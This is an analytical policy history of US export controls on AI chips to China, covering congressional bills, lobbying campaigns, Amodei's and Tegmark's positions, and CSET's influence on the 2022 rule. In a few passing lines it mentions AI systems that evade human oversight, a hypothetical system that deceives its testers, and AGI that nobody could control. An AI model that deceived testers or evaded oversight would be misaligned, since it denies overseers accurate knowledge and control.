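Jensen Huang testified on 3 December 2026 before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Its chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, told him there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott added that the race was "not simply about market share", the measure Sriram Krishnan had proposed for the White House. Scott wanted to permanently block advanced chips from going to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the rules.

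Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", so Sacks might count her among the people he criticises. But she treated that issue separately from chips. "No matter your view of AI regulation generally," she said, she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Her motives may be mixed, but Scott, who did not mention any danger from AI itself, could still accept her argument about chips.

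Several conservative organisations make the same argument. In August 2026 American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action urged House leaders to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. They called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the means to challenge American dominance (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). At the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that usually favours free markets, Scissors and Wong accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" (2026, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*). The House China committee applauded the House's passage of a bill against renting chips to adversaries (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*).

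None of these people gave AI safety as a reason. Their support shows that rivalry with China is enough to persuade people who have little sympathy for effective altruism, which counts against the claim that the controls could not exist without the AI safety movement. They may still have had contact with the movement, since its donors have funded a wide range of policy institutes and only a check of each group's finances could rule out a connection. A letter written in 2026 also can't show why officials acted in 2022.

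Another argument for the controls holds whether or not AI is dangerous. Josh Marshall, a liberal journalist who says export policy is outside his expertise, made it in Talking Points Memo's *Are Tighter Export Controls Coming for NVIDIA Processors?* (2026). Opponents of AI regulation often say that America must accept the risks of rapid development, or China will overtake it. If staying ahead is worth those risks, Marshall reasoned, it must also be worth giving up some chip sales. Huang can answer with his platform argument, but Marshall thought it sounded more like a defence of Nvidia's market share.

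### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered five main bills on chip controls since 2025. None of them had become law by 5 December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to countries of concern | Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill in December 2025 |
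| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control renting American chips over a network, as it controls exports | The House passed it in January 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and similar countries for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Leaders agreed to add it to the new defence bill |
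| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Leaders agreed to add it to the new defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment in China, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls | Leaders agreed to add it to the new defence bill |

Shortly before the hearing on 3 December, Scott gave the last approval that the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts needed to join the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that he had not backed them before. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other measures like to attach them to it. This failed for the GAIN AI Act,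 whose sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, complained at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired "dozens of lobbyists" to defeat it.

Banks also leads the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he introduced in April 2026. Two Republicans and three Democrats cosponsored it, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). Banks has argued that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority" (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). He presents the bill as writing Trump's restrictions into law, since Trump had kept Blackwell chips, Nvidia's best at the time, from China. But it would also let Congress stop sales that Trump wanted to allow. In August, Chalfant reported that the White House opposed all three measures.

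The Remote Access Security Act was less controversial. It had sponsors from both parties and passed the House 369 to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The lobbying group FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorses it as the way to close a "dangerous loophole". The November 2026 rule closed part of that loophole by placing a condition on chip sales, while the bill would give BIS direct authority over chip rentals. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act also addresses the subject.

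### The campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Mast wanted Congress to review chip sales the way it reviews arms sales. The bill got little public attention until 15 January 2026, the day after Trump's approval of the H200 became formal. Then about a dozen right-wing influencers attacked it on X within 27 hours of each other, according to Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*.

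Laura Loomer, a conservative activist with 1.8 million followers, called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". An account named Wall Street Mav wrote that anti-Trump Republicans and former Obama and Biden staffers were orchestrating it. According to Reuters, the post also claimed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had hired former Biden staffers to push the issue. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, reposted it with the comment "Correct."

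Several of the attacks were false. One influencer wrote that "a long list of degenerate Democrats" sponsored the bill, but every sponsor at the time was a Republican. Loomer warned that a Democratic House could use the bill to "greenlight" sales to China, but it only gave Congress the power to block them. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* also found that several accounts used the same phrases and that two made the same typing error, a small L in place of the capital I in "AI". Its author, Tyler Johnston, suspected that a public relations firm had paid for the posts, but he acknowledged that he couldn't prove it and that allies might simply have shared talking points. Sacks may have meant to endorse only the point about the president's authority.

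Mast told Axios (2026) that his job was "not to be a yes-man to David Sacks" or Huang. An unnamed White House ally called Mast "Huawei's Employee of the Month", while Nvidia said the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors. On 21 January Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2, after adding a two-year ban on Blackwell sales. Senators later cut the ban to 18 months. One person told Reuters that the campaign had made the bill more likely to pass.

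In May 2025 Sacks said that people who feared AI were passing themselves off as China hawks. The post he endorsed eight months later blamed Democrats, Trump's Republican enemies and the AI company Anthropic. It did not accuse anyone of fearing AI, though readers who knew Sacks's earlier remarks could have taken the mention of Anthropic that way. Neither account fits Mast, who wanted to make sure American chips "cannot be used by the Chinese military".

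Some people concerned about AI's risks were involved, however. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that also campaigns for AI regulation, gave the committee's Republicans a fact sheet answering criticisms of the bill. The group said that China had admitted it could not beat America in AI without better chips, and that the bill would speed up exports to allies. Sacks could call this another case of rebranding. But Microsoft, American Compass and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies had also endorsed the bill, and Republicans who already distrusted China needed little persuading.

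### A safety argument in a hawk's speech

The House debate on the Remote Access Security Act shows that ideas about AI safety can turn up among hawks unintentionally. Speakers talked mainly about keeping American technology from China, and several also named Russia, Iran or North Korea. Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the bill, called remote access a tool for the Chinese Communist Party to get around the controls. Bill Huizenga of Michigan said that if China can't buy a chip, it shouldn't be able to rent one.

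But in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, also said he did not want adversaries to train AI that could enable weapons of mass destruction, automated cyber attacks, or "systems that evade human oversight". The safety movement's greatest fear is AI that evades human oversight. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI lists the same three dangers in the same sequence, as part of its definition of the models that the government should watch most closely. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

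Baumgartner may not have written the list himself. His example of a Chinese firm renting chips in an overseas data centre is almost word for word the one the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) published three weeks earlier to explain the Senate version of the bill. The sponsors' offices had evidently shared material, and someone who helped prepare it probably knew Biden's order, a connection that Baumgartner's party and hostility to China would not reveal on their own.

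The phrase may have had no effect on the law. Under the text printed in the Congressional Record, the Commerce Secretary only has to decide that someone's use of a chip might seriously endanger American security or foreign policy, and the committee had already approved the bill 51 to 0. But the episode shows that hawks can repeat safety arguments, so their support for a policy doesn't rule out that those arguments played a part in it.

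### Amodei's argument

Amodei is the most prominent supporter of the controls with clear ties to the safety movement. Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that letting China have chips such as the H200 would be "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

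He had explained his reasoning more carefully in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI that could outperform almost all humans at almost everything within a few years, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, it and the United States might both have such AI, and China might put more of its effort into military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead, because very capable AI would help them build even better AI. A China hawk who expected rapid AI progress could accept this argument without worrying that AI might escape human control.

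In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published a year later, Amodei added a reason that comes from the safety movement. Companies in democracies can't easily slow down to make their systems safe if an authoritarian rival is close behind. Denying that rival chips gives the companies a longer lead, and they can use part of it to work on safety. For example, if the best Chinese model were two years behind, American developers could delay a dangerous system for six months and still be well ahead.

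The two reasons support the same policy now but could support different ones later. Suppose American developers had a two-year lead and found that their newest system deceived its testers. Someone who cared only about the rivalry would want to keep the whole lead and might deploy the system anyway, while someone who followed Amodei's reasoning would use up some of the lead to fix it. The AI Diffusion Rule's sentence about allowing time for "safety mitigations" resembles Amodei's reasoning, and nothing like it appears in Sullivan's speech.

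Critics reply that Amodei wants protection from competitors. Milton Mueller makes this accusation against the leading AI laboratories in general, and Huang has hinted at it. Anthropic does stand to gain, since its Chinese competitors would have less computing power. It also buys many chips, which might be easier to get if Nvidia sold fewer abroad. But the controls don't protect it from OpenAI or Google, its closest rivals, which would benefit just as much. Attacking Nvidia's sales could also damage Anthropic's relationship with an important supplier. Commercial interest may well have made Amodei more willing to speak out, but it doesn't explain his view that companies should give up part of their lead.

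Amodei's support for the controls is weak evidence about where they came from. In October 2022 Anthropic was less than two years old and had not released a product. His essays and his remark at Davos came after the main Biden rules. A safety advocate who already believed in holding China back would welcome such a rule even if he and his company had done nothing to bring it about. To show that the movement caused a rule, a critic would need evidence of what its members told officials before the rule was written.

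### Safety advocates who doubt the controls

Other people who fear an AI catastrophe think Amodei's strategy could help cause one. In *The Hopium Wars*, published in October 2024, Max Tegmark attacked what Amodei had called an "entente" strategy, in which democracies would reach artificial general intelligence first while holding China back. Tegmark is an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He argued that nobody knows how to control such a system, so the country that builds it first will not control it either. He wanted the United States and China each to impose binding safety standards at home, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same.

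Tegmark was criticising the race more than the chip controls, but the controls could make that race worse in at least two ways. They give China a reason to speed up its own chip industry and to treat AI as a contest for survival. They may also make Chinese officials suspect that any American proposal for safety limits is another attempt to hold China back. In July 2026, when the three chip bills entered the Senate's defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This reaction suggests resentment, but it isn't evidence that China would have agreed to limits on AI if the United States had kept selling it chips.

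Supporters can answer that a country far behind has more reason to negotiate, and that access to chips is something valuable to offer it. Sullivan also thought close diplomacy could keep the rivalry from getting out of control. Diplomacy could matter even to people who want to stop AI development altogether, because the coordinated pause that MIRI raised in its comment on the AI Diffusion Rule would probably need China's agreement. Governments would also have to know where the chips were to enforce the pause.

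Another problem with Amodei's hope that developers will use their lead to work on safety is that the lead belongs to the country, not to any one company. If American developers were a year ahead of China but within a month of each other, a company that stopped for three months would fall behind its American rivals long before China caught up. Export controls can't fix that, so the companies would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

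Members of the movement disagree about chip policy, though Sacks writes as if they had a single position. Amodei and Tegmark both think AI could be catastrophic, but Amodei wants to use chips to keep China behind, while Tegmark wants the two countries to restrain themselves. Fear of AI alone does not determine either position. Amodei's also depends on believing that a Chinese lead would be especially dangerous and that American developers would use extra time well. An official with no view about runaway AI could support the 2022 rule solely out of fear of China. The movement could still have influenced that rule through members who agreed with Amodei, particularly if they were advising the government before he spoke out.

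## Who originated the October 2022 chip controls

Former staff of a think tank founded with Open Philanthropy money did much of the work on the October 2022 rule. Before joining the government, they had argued in print for its restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The rule's ban on selling the best AI chips to anyone in China went further than the think tank had advised. Both parts built on measures American officials had taken against particular Chinese organisations since 2015, four years before the think tank opened.

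### Precedents from 2015 to 2021

In February 2015, under President Obama, BIS put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List because it believed their supercomputers were helping with nuclear explosives. Intel could no longer sell its Xeon processors for such machines. Flynn (2020) presented the case as a warning in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. China used processors it had designed itself in a new supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight, which was the world's fastest for two years. Its chip designers gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

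The first Trump administration targeted individual companies. In April 2018 it barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a telecoms manufacturer that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted most of its business within weeks, and Trump lifted the ban that July in return for a fine. Later that year BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker that had just built a $6 billion factory and was accused of stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron. According to *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020), the staff of one American equipment supplier "packed up and left" the same day. Engineers soon followed from two other American suppliers and from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Fujian Jinhua stopped operating in 2019, which showed that a Chinese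 chip factory would not run for long without foreign machines.

The Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but this worked poorly at first because it did not cover chips made abroad, as Bown explained in *The Missing Chips* (2021). In 2020 the administration fixed this by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that any factory made for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC complied. Trump officials also put SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

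BIS targeted supercomputing again in June 2019, when it added Sugon and related companies to the Entity List. This forced AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, out of a joint venture with Sugon to design processors. In April 2021, under Biden, BIS added seven more supercomputing organisations to the list for supporting the Chinese military.

These measures applied to named organisations, and officials justified them by citing concerns about weapons, theft or the security of telecoms networks. None of them required a belief that AI might become uncontrollable. The April 2021 listing is the least clear example, because people from the think tank had begun to arrive at the White House by then, but it continued a practice already six years old. In the October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited all three sets of supercomputer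 listings and claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations it had already listed.

### A think tank founded to reduce AI risk

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in early 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run MIRI, investigated the proposal. Critics could point to this grant as a clear link between the safety movement and chip policy.

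But Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET do not look like a plan to hold China back. On its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it said that governments would face more and more decisions about AI and would need good advice. It worried about accidents and about dangers that no single country intends, such as arms races. It thought national-security officials were too focused on technological superiority, and that "the single-minded pursuit" of it could make those dangers much worse. This is nearly the opposite of Sullivan's policy of keeping as large a lead as possible. Open Philanthropy also saw a risk that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and bring about harmful regulation.

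CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation and had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom directed. Open Philanthropy said he broadly shared its interest in finding cost-effective ways to do as much good as possible. His founding team included Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, as well as the CIA's former lead analyst on Chinese science and technology, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, and a retired military appeals judge. Many of these people would have had opinions about China regardless of who funded their work.

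### What CSET's researchers recommended

Saif Khan, a researcher with a background in physics and intellectual-property law, wrote most of CSET's work on chips. He began with chipmaking equipment. In December 2019, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified lithography as the main point where other countries could block China. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the necessary equipment. Chipmakers name each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and leading AI chips needed 16 or less. Khan estimated that without foreign machines, China's factories would eventually be limited to 90 nanometres at best.

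The control list already covered lithography equipment for chips of 45 nanometres and below, but officials often granted licences. Khan suggested that officials could deny most of these licences instead. He wanted to keep China dependent on imported chips, so he did not propose ending chip sales to China.

Two months later, Carrick Flynn, who had also come to CSET from the Future of Humanity Institute, explicitly distinguished controls on chipmaking equipment, which he called a high priority, from broad controls on AI chips, which he thought would be counterproductive for the time being. He argued that if China could still buy the machines, a chip ban would only encourage it to make its own chips, as it had after losing access to Intel's. If the United States controlled the machines first, it could keep selling chips to ordinary Chinese customers and threaten to withhold them from anyone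 who used them for weapons or repression.

Khan's 2020 papers provided background for the controls. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, published in April, Khan (2020) argued that America and its allies should maintain, if not increase, their lead in AI chips. His October survey of existing controls found that the general control list covered some specialised chips but not graphics processors, the type that Nvidia sells for AI. A Chinese company could therefore buy as many graphics processors as it liked unless it was blacklisted or worked for the military.

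In January 2021, CSET published its most detailed plan, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021). Khan recommended that the United States and its allies first slow the construction of advanced chip factories in China by withholding machines and materials. If that failed, they should consider withholding design software and licences to chip designs. If either approach kept China dependent on imports, they should control who in China could get advanced chips and for what purposes.

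He compared four places to draw the line for factory equipment. The figures below are his estimates.

| Factories cut off at | Cost to China of using older chips, compared with 5 nm | Chinese equipment market affected in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times as much | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times as much | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times as much | $1.1 billion |
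| 5 nm and below | Less than twice as much | None |

A limit at 16 nanometres would have made computing much more expensive for China, while costing equipment makers about a seventh as much business as a limit at 28 nanometres. BIS chose 16 nanometres for the most important category, logic chips, which do a computer's calculations.

Khan was much more cautious about the chips themselves. He wanted to deny them to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies working with the military, but to permit sales "for peaceful, commercial uses". Chinese customers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year Beijing spent subsidising its own industry. He warned that broad controls on those sales could severely and irreparably harm American chip companies.

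One boxed proposal in the paper comes directly from the AI safety movement's concerns. Khan, who joined the White House three months after writing it, suggested that sellers report who was buying AI chips and how many, and that governments then cut off developers whose unsafe conduct might start a "race to the bottom" on safety. This is the kind of compute governance that worries David Sacks.

### The commission's report

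Like CSET, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was working on the subject. Congress had created the commission in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chairman. The 15 members included Matheny and senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Oracle later complained that officials had taken their ideas from an ivory tower, although it had been represented on the commission.

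In its final report of March 2021, the commission urged the United States to stay "two generations ahead" of China in chip manufacturing, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. It wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join the United States in presumptively denying licences for advanced lithography machines. This was essentially Khan's proposal, and because Matheny sat on the commission, the agreement between the two bodies is not independent confirmation. But commissioners from the Pentagon and the largest technology companies also endorsed the recommendation.

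The commission said the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", Klein reported in the South China Morning Post. It sought a two-generation lead, the kind of relative goal that Sullivan rejected in September 2022. By then, the administration had become more ambitious than either outside body that had advised it.

### From the think tank to the White House

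By the end of 2021, several people from CSET and the commission were working for Biden.

| Person | Earlier work | Post under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET; member of the commission | Deputy director for national security at the White House science office, 2021 to mid-2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council staff under Obama; CSET | Senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, from January 2021 |
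| Saif Khan | CSET | Director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, from April 2021 |
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor; CSET | White House staff from 2021, later special adviser on AI |
| Chris McGuire | Led research at the commission | White House staff |

The fullest account of what they did comes from The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. Several called Chhabra a key architect of the policy because he got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. Khan helped design the controls. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra knew "exactly what he was doing the day he got in" and that the group stretched existing law "as far as it could go".

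They were following instructions as well as pursuing their own ideas. During the transition, before Biden took office, someone told them to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. The Wire China does not say who. Sullivan backed the work, and the group later extended the plan to AI chips and to goods made in other countries. Biden approved the controls by early 2022. He told his staff to be "surgical" about the controls but to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China.

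Matheny left in mid-2022 to run the RAND Corporation, so he was there for the decision but not for the final months. Raimondo and Estevez at the Commerce Department then issued the rule with Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export policy, and none of the three came from CSET.

Officials hurried to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 added to the urgency. China held them, firing missiles into the sea around the island, after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. One former official said the rule was not a response to the exercises, but that they "clarified" the need to act quickly. That month the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and the full rule followed on 7 October.

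This account is weaker because many of the officials spoke anonymously, and because they spoke in 2025, when they had reasons to defend a policy that Trump was taking apart. But it does not minimise CSET's role, and people trying to hide the connection would not have described it so freely.

### The recommendations and the rule compared

The Bureau of Industry and Security's accompanying press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), divides the rule into nine parts. The table compares the important ones with Khan's January 2021 plan and with what the government had already done.

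| October 2022 rule | Khan's plan | Earlier government practice |
|---|---|---|
| Presumes denial of licences for goods going to advanced chip factories that Chinese companies own | Recommended | Similar treatment of Fujian Jinhua and, for its most advanced chips, SMIC |
| Reviews multinationals' factories in China case by case | Recommended exempting them, on conditions | A licence-free scheme for trusted importers |
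| Needs a licence for parts that help China build its own chipmaking machines | Recommended for parts of the most advanced lithography machines | No general rule |
| Presumes denial for advanced AI chips going to anyone in China | Opposed a broad ban | Bans for named buyers and military uses |
| Covers AI chips made abroad with American technology | Offered as an option, to be used narrowly | The 2020 rule for Huawei |
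| Needs a licence for goods going to Chinese supercomputers | Recommended denying chips to supercomputing organisations | Listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021 |
| Restricts Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories | Recommended controls on technical data, partly to prevent repairs | Similar limits on helping with weapons programmes |
| Takes effect without matching rules in allied countries | Recommended acting with allies or not at all | Most action against Huawei |
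| Contains no control on renting computing power | Recommended one for large purchases | None |

Khan's proposals match the October 2022 controls most closely in their treatment of factories. He had proposed a presumption of denial when the buyer was a Chinese factory, with more lenient treatment for factories in China that belonged to American and allied companies. BIS did both. It also set one of the limits he had analysed, but added separate limits for two kinds of memory chip. Khan may have written these clauses, and taken alone they would reasonably suggest that he did.

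The argument for going first also resembles Khan's. He had suggested that the Dutch and Japanese would be more likely to control their machines if the United States put "skin in the game" by controlling its own. In October 2022 Estevez used the same phrase to defend acting alone. The phrase is common, so the shared wording proves little, but the reasoning is the same. In January 2023 the two allies agreed to follow. Khan, however, had planned to get their agreement first, because controls by the United States alone could send customers to foreign suppliers.

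The ban on AI chips departs furthest from CSET's advice. Khan and Flynn had wanted China to keep buying American chips, partly because the threat of cutting off the supply would give Washington influence over how China used AI. BIS instead cut off the supply of AI chips immediately. Flynn had objected to controlling chips before chipmaking machines, and BIS met that objection by controlling both at once, but this did not address Khan's warning about lost sales.

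Officials probably widened the ban because they had stopped believing they could tell a civilian buyer from a military one. Gregory Allen gave this reason in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published soon after the rule. The United States had already banned sales of such chips to the Chinese military, but China deliberately blurs the boundary between its military and its companies. BIS used similar reasoning in the rule to justify restricting what Americans could do for Chinese chip factories. Both a China hawk and someone who wanted to slow all Chinese AI for safety reasons could easily reach that conclusion. The published record does not show who first proposed the wider ban inside the government.

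Other clauses had little to do with CSET. The restriction on American citizens and residents came from an older power to stop them helping foreign weapons programmes. BIS stretched that power to cover people who serviced machines in ordinary-looking factories. The supercomputer clause turned seven years of individual listings into a general rule. BIS left out the proposal that most resembled compute governance, which would have had sellers report their AI-chip customers so that governments could cut off unsafe developers.

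### An early reaction from effective altruists

A week after the rule came out, poppinfresh (2022) posted *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Poppinfresh summarised Allen's analysis and asked how the rule would affect the risk of human extinction. The author was "surprised by the strength of the new policies" and didn't know whether the rule would slow Chinese AI by years or by decades, make war more or less likely, or prevent the US and China from cooperating on pandemics.

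The people who replied disagreed. One was impressed that someone in the government had "actually thought through" how to hurt China's chip industry without doing too much damage elsewhere. Another thought the rule would delay Chinese AI by a few years but raise the chance of war. He also thought the United States could no longer use chips as leverage for safety standards, roughly the influence Khan and Flynn had hoped to keep. A third expected the rule to persuade China that it was in an arms race and should invest more in AI.

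The post is only weak evidence that the movement did not campaign for a ban on AI chips. Members would presumably have known what they thought of a ban they had campaigned for, but the people who wrote the rule could not have discussed it on a public website, and the post's author assumed that effective altruists whose work it affected already knew about it. One commenter also named CSET as one of two leading think tanks that "explicitly care" about existential risk from AI. Ordinary members may have been surprised by a rule that a few well-placed people had spent two years preparing.

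### How much the movement contributed

The claim about analysis is largely true for chipmaking equipment. CSET's researchers worked out which machines China could not replace, which countries sold them and where limits would do the most damage, and the rule shares several unusual features with their plan. Allen, who doesn't work for CSET, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government. As McGuire said, his colleagues had found a "chokepoint" and the Trump administration had shown they had the legal tools to use it. CSET's analysis does not explain the ban on AI chips, which its published work had advised against.

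Open Philanthropy's money also mattered, because CSET would not have existed without it. The foundation gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing its total to about $102 million. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a separate grant of $2 million in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity, so Open Philanthropy was not the only donor, but it was by far the largest. Its money paid for an institution that produced the analysis and employed people who later entered government. There is no sign that it paid for a particular conclusion about chips, and its stated worry about the pursuit of superiority seems at odds with this rule.

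The claim about staff is the strongest part of the charge. Chhabra led the work and Khan helped design the controls, and both came from CSET. It is less clear that this made them representatives of the safety movement. Matheny had long-standing ties to it, but Chhabra had worked on national security under Obama, and Buchanan was a scholar of cyber conflict. They also needed the agreement of officials in other departments who had no connection to CSET. When the departments argued in 2023 over how powerful a chip Nvidia could sell to China, Commerce wanted to allow one roughly as good as a chip it was about to ban, but Defense, Energy, State and the White House all refused.

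There is less evidence that fear of an AI catastrophe was the motive. Besides military and surveillance reasons, BIS cited an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. Sullivan evidently saw the foreign direct product rule as a general-purpose tool. At a Christmas party in 2021, according to two people who spoke to The Wire China, he asked why the United States shouldn't use it on Russia as well, and the administration did so two months later. But Khan had made a safety argument for controlling AI chips in January 2021, and he is unlikely to have forgotten it when he designed the controls. He could have had it in mind while writing a rule that his superiors wanted for other reasons.

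A belief that AI would be extremely powerful is easier to find than a fear of it. Allen wrote in October 2022 that the policy showed the Biden administration "believes the hype about the transformative potential of AI". Some effective altruists use "transformative AI" to mean AI that causes a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. One forum member thought it very unlikely that officials meant anything like that, since by 2022 every large company was describing AI as the future. The commission's leaders, Schmidt and Work, held a strong version of the belief but did not come from the safety movement. They wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that Americans had not yet grappled with how profoundly AI would affect the economy, national security and welfare.

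Economic competition may also have been a reason for the controls, though neither side of the argument likes to mention it. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that stopping the Chinese military was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", and that the controls were really about economic competition. Ball was not involved in the 2022 decision, and Khan had explicitly warned against using controls for purely economic ends. But Biden told his staff to go for the jugular on economic and technological competition, and he may not have kept the military and economic aims separate.

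The two halves of the rule were not equally likely to have come without CSET. Some controls on chipmaking equipment were probably on their way. Trump officials had cut off Fujian Jinhua, restricted SMIC and lobbied the Dutch before anyone from CSET had a White House job. In October 2020, Layton argued in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* for controlling such equipment on military grounds. That case was not wholly separate from CSET's, because China Tech Threat, the campaign Layton worked with, also promoted Khan's research in *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage*. The first Huawei restrictions had failed when officials didn't understand the supply chain, and without CSET the equipment controls might well have come later and worked less well.

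The ban on AI chips is harder to judge. Before 2022 the government had blocked chips only for particular buyers and uses, and neither CSET nor the commission had publicly asked it to block them for all of China. Biden and Sullivan wanted a larger lead over China, Nvidia was about to release a much better chip, and no existing control would have kept it from most Chinese companies. A different staff might have made the same decision, or might only have added another dozen names to the Entity List, as their predecessors had done each time since 2015.

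## Who shaped the AI Diffusion Rule

The officials who wrote the 2022 rule drew on research about which machines China could not replace. Other officials began work on the AI Diffusion Rule about a year before its release, and they could also draw on newer research about how governments might use chips to steer AI anywhere in the world. Some of the people who did that newer research feared an AI catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy funded several of the institutions where they worked. If fear of catastrophe shaped any of the chip rules, the evidence should be strongest for this one. It is stronger in some respects, but much of the rule's design came from officials' trouble licensing chip sales to the Persian Gulf.

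### Why researchers thought chips could be governed

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explained the theory in detail. Its 19 authors included OpenAI employees, academics at Oxford and Cambridge, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Lennart Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. He later moved to RAND and became one of the best-known analysts of chip policy.

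They started from the three technical ingredients of an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it for almost nothing and send it abroad, but a chip is a physical object that only one customer can have at a time. They thought four properties of chips made them well suited to regulation.

Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep someone from using them by blocking delivery, whereas it can do little to stop people reading a published algorithm. Chips are also quantifiable, because officials can count them and measure their speed, as BIS does with TPP, but nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. Because few companies can design the best chips, manufacture them or build the necessary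 lithography machines, a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms and countries.

This matters only if building powerful AI takes a lot of compute. The authors pointed out that the compute used to train notable systems had grown 350 million-fold in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The compute a dollar could buy had doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from higher spending. Companies kept spending because larger training runs reliably produced better models.

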